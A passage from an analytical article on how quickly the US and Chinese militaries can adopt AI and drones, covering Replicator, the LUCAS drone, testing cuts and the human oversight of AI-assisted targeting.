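| Industrial challenges | A builder of unmanned ships competes with AI data centres for the same engines | Output rises, but shortages of parts and high labour costs remain |
| Testing | The Fire Scout unmanned helicopter flew in 2013 but was not ready for operations until 2019 | Faster, but weapons still have to be reasonably safe and reliable |
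| Integration | In 2024 a warship captain fighting the Houthis postponed an AI update he did not trust | Remains difficult at any level of urgency |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited an hour for permission to fire | Some steps speed up, but commanders keep control of lethal force |

The Apache case shows how an armed force can waste a head start. In Iraq in 2006, an Army brigade paired Apaches with drones and raised its success rate from 80% to as much as 95%, according to its commander. From 2014 the Army tried to build on this with the Shadow, an ageing drone that was slow to launch and could not fly in weather that Apaches handled easily. Some units deployed without their Shadows. Steckler's squadron won the Army's award for best aviation battalion in 2021, partly for persisting with the pairing. The Army was still publishing papers praising the pairing in 2024,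 months after announcing that it would end the programme.

Steckler's predictions about a total war rest on analogies with the Second World War and Ukraine. He points out that the United States had two years to prepare before it entered the Second World War. Ukraine was desperate for American F-16 fighters, but the first arrived 15 months after the May 2023 agreement to send them, and pilots needed several more months before they could use them consistently. He concludes that what a military has built, tested and practised before a war will matter far more than what it can improvise afterwards. That seems right for fighter aircraft and for drones made in the millions, but less certain for weapons made from parts already in a warehouse, such as the bunker-busting bomb of 1991.

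### Software and drones

Drones take longer to deploy at scale than a new AI model because each one has to be manufactured. In August 2023 the Biden administration launched Replicator, promising several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025, the program had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while many Ukrainian drones cost less than $1,000.

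Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a main cause of its limited deliveries. To avoid creating a new organisation, the Pentagon had given Replicator no budget of its own, so it had to use the armed services' existing money and contracts. A committee of the services chose the drones. A shortage of American manufacturing capacity also limited deliveries.

LUCAS, an American attack drone, was much faster. The Pentagon displayed it in July 2025 and, less than eight months later, used it in the first 13 days of the war with Iran, according to CENTCOM. Its maker, SpektreWorks, which may have had as few as 15 employees, received a $30 million contract. But LUCAS is a copy of Iran's Shahed, so its engineers started with a weapon that had already worked in combat. The Pentagon has not published how many it used. At the widely reported price of about $35,000 each,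 the contract would have bought fewer than 900. LUCAS is a good example of quick first use, but nobody outside the programme can tell how quickly SpektreWorks could supply tens of thousands.

One company also claims it took a cruise missile from concept to flight test in 16 weeks. No independent source appears to have confirmed this, and no production figures appear to be public. Even if the claim is true, it covers only the time before a successful test, and the deployment lag starts after that test. Fire Scout, for example, took six years to go from first flight to operations.

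The Army wants to make or buy millions of small drones within two to three years. Chinese companies supply about 90% of the American commercial drone market, but American rules restrict the use of Chinese components in weapons. Steckler quotes a drone manufacturer who said building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive". That is probably an exaggeration, though American labour costs about ten times as much as Ukrainian labour. In the first round of a Pentagon drone competition worth over $1 billion, a Ukrainian company working with a British partner beat the American entrants by more than ten points out of 100.

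Until drones can fly themselves reliably, more drones will also require more pilots. Ukraine trained over 50,000 pilots in 2025, and its soldiers say a new one takes about three months to become minimally effective. An American course launched that year lasts three weeks and runs six times a year. Steckler expects many cheap drones with human pilots and far fewer big autonomous ones over the next few years.

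### How fast is China?

China made "intelligentised" warfare, which relies heavily on AI, an official goal in 2019. It has some industrial advantages the United States lacks, since Chinese companies make more than 80% of the world's commercial drones and a growing share of the simpler chips that drones need. Steckler also says China is investing in ways to spread new technology through its forces. China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms.

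Most public evidence about China's military AI comes from prototypes, patents and purchasing notices. In February 2025 the state arms company Norinco showed a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's AI and could carry out support missions on its own. Later that year Reuters examined Chinese military research and procurement records but could not establish whether all the systems they described had been built. The large military parade in Beijing that September included new unmanned aircraft and submarines, but displaying them did not show whether crews knew how to use them.

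Chinese officers seem to face many of the same problems as Americans. In 2024 Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles on AI and warfare and found concerns about poor data, inadequate testing, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not trust. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its forces have had no chance to test AI in combat on the scale of the campaign against Iran.

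American auditors, journalists and former officers publish detailed accounts of American failures, while China keeps most of its own secret. Comparing the American record with Chinese announcements therefore makes China look faster than it may be, though this doesn't prove that China is slower. In the late 1950s, similar gaps in American knowledge helped produce the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles.

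### A lead of months and the cost of haste

If armed forces need years to absorb AI, a lead of a few months in AI models should be worth little. Maven's first nine years support this view, because a better model would not have connected the military's sensors or persuaded a wary captain to install an update.

But a military has to do much of this work only once. After the Pentagon built GenAI.mil and cleared Google's cloud for it, Google could apparently add a new model in a day. A few months' lead in models could therefore matter more to a military that has already reorganised around AI than it did to the American military in 2026.

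Even then, the military has to receive the model before the lead is gone. The eight-week wait for Gemini 3.1 Pro would have used up about half of a three- or four-month American lead over Chinese models. Commanders also need to be able to act on the better model's output, and in Iran, claimed targeting capacity already far exceeded the number of strikes.

The pressure to move faster has more immediate risks. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which means accepting AI that may not do quite what its users intend. He listed testing and certification among the areas where the Pentagon should remove "blockers", and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. The board can't waive realistic field tests of weapons, which Congress requires, but the Pentagon had already cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74%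 and the office's budget by 80% in May 2025.

Earlier programmes suggest that skipping tests may not even save time. The THAAD missile defence system repeatedly failed tests in the 1990s, which its maker, Lockheed, blamed on rushed development and poor quality control. The Army received its first system in 2008, 16 years after the contract. Limited testing left the Switchblade unprepared for the jamming in Ukraine. Steckler would let soldiers test cheap drones in the field, as Ukraine does, but he wants more testing staff for more complex weapons, partly because soldiers will not use systems they don't trust.

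Faster targeting also leaves less time for human judgement. If 20 people, as many as in the exercise cell, had to check 5,000 proposed targets in a 12-hour day, each target would get less than three minutes of one person's attention. The real staff is surely larger, and CSIS maintains that Maven speeds up decisions without making them less rigorous. The military is investigating an air strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab that killed more than 175 children and teachers. Steckler does not claim that AI was responsible.

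The rules for newer tools are also unclear. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon keeps limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok* notes that the launch announcement for the military ChatGPT did not state whether those limits cover it.

Competition with China is only one reason for these risks. Eight months before Hegseth's memorandum, the Pentagon presented the cut to its testing office as a way to save money. But the memorandum justifies its waivers and tolerance of error by the need to win a race that, according to Hegseth, the United States is already leading.
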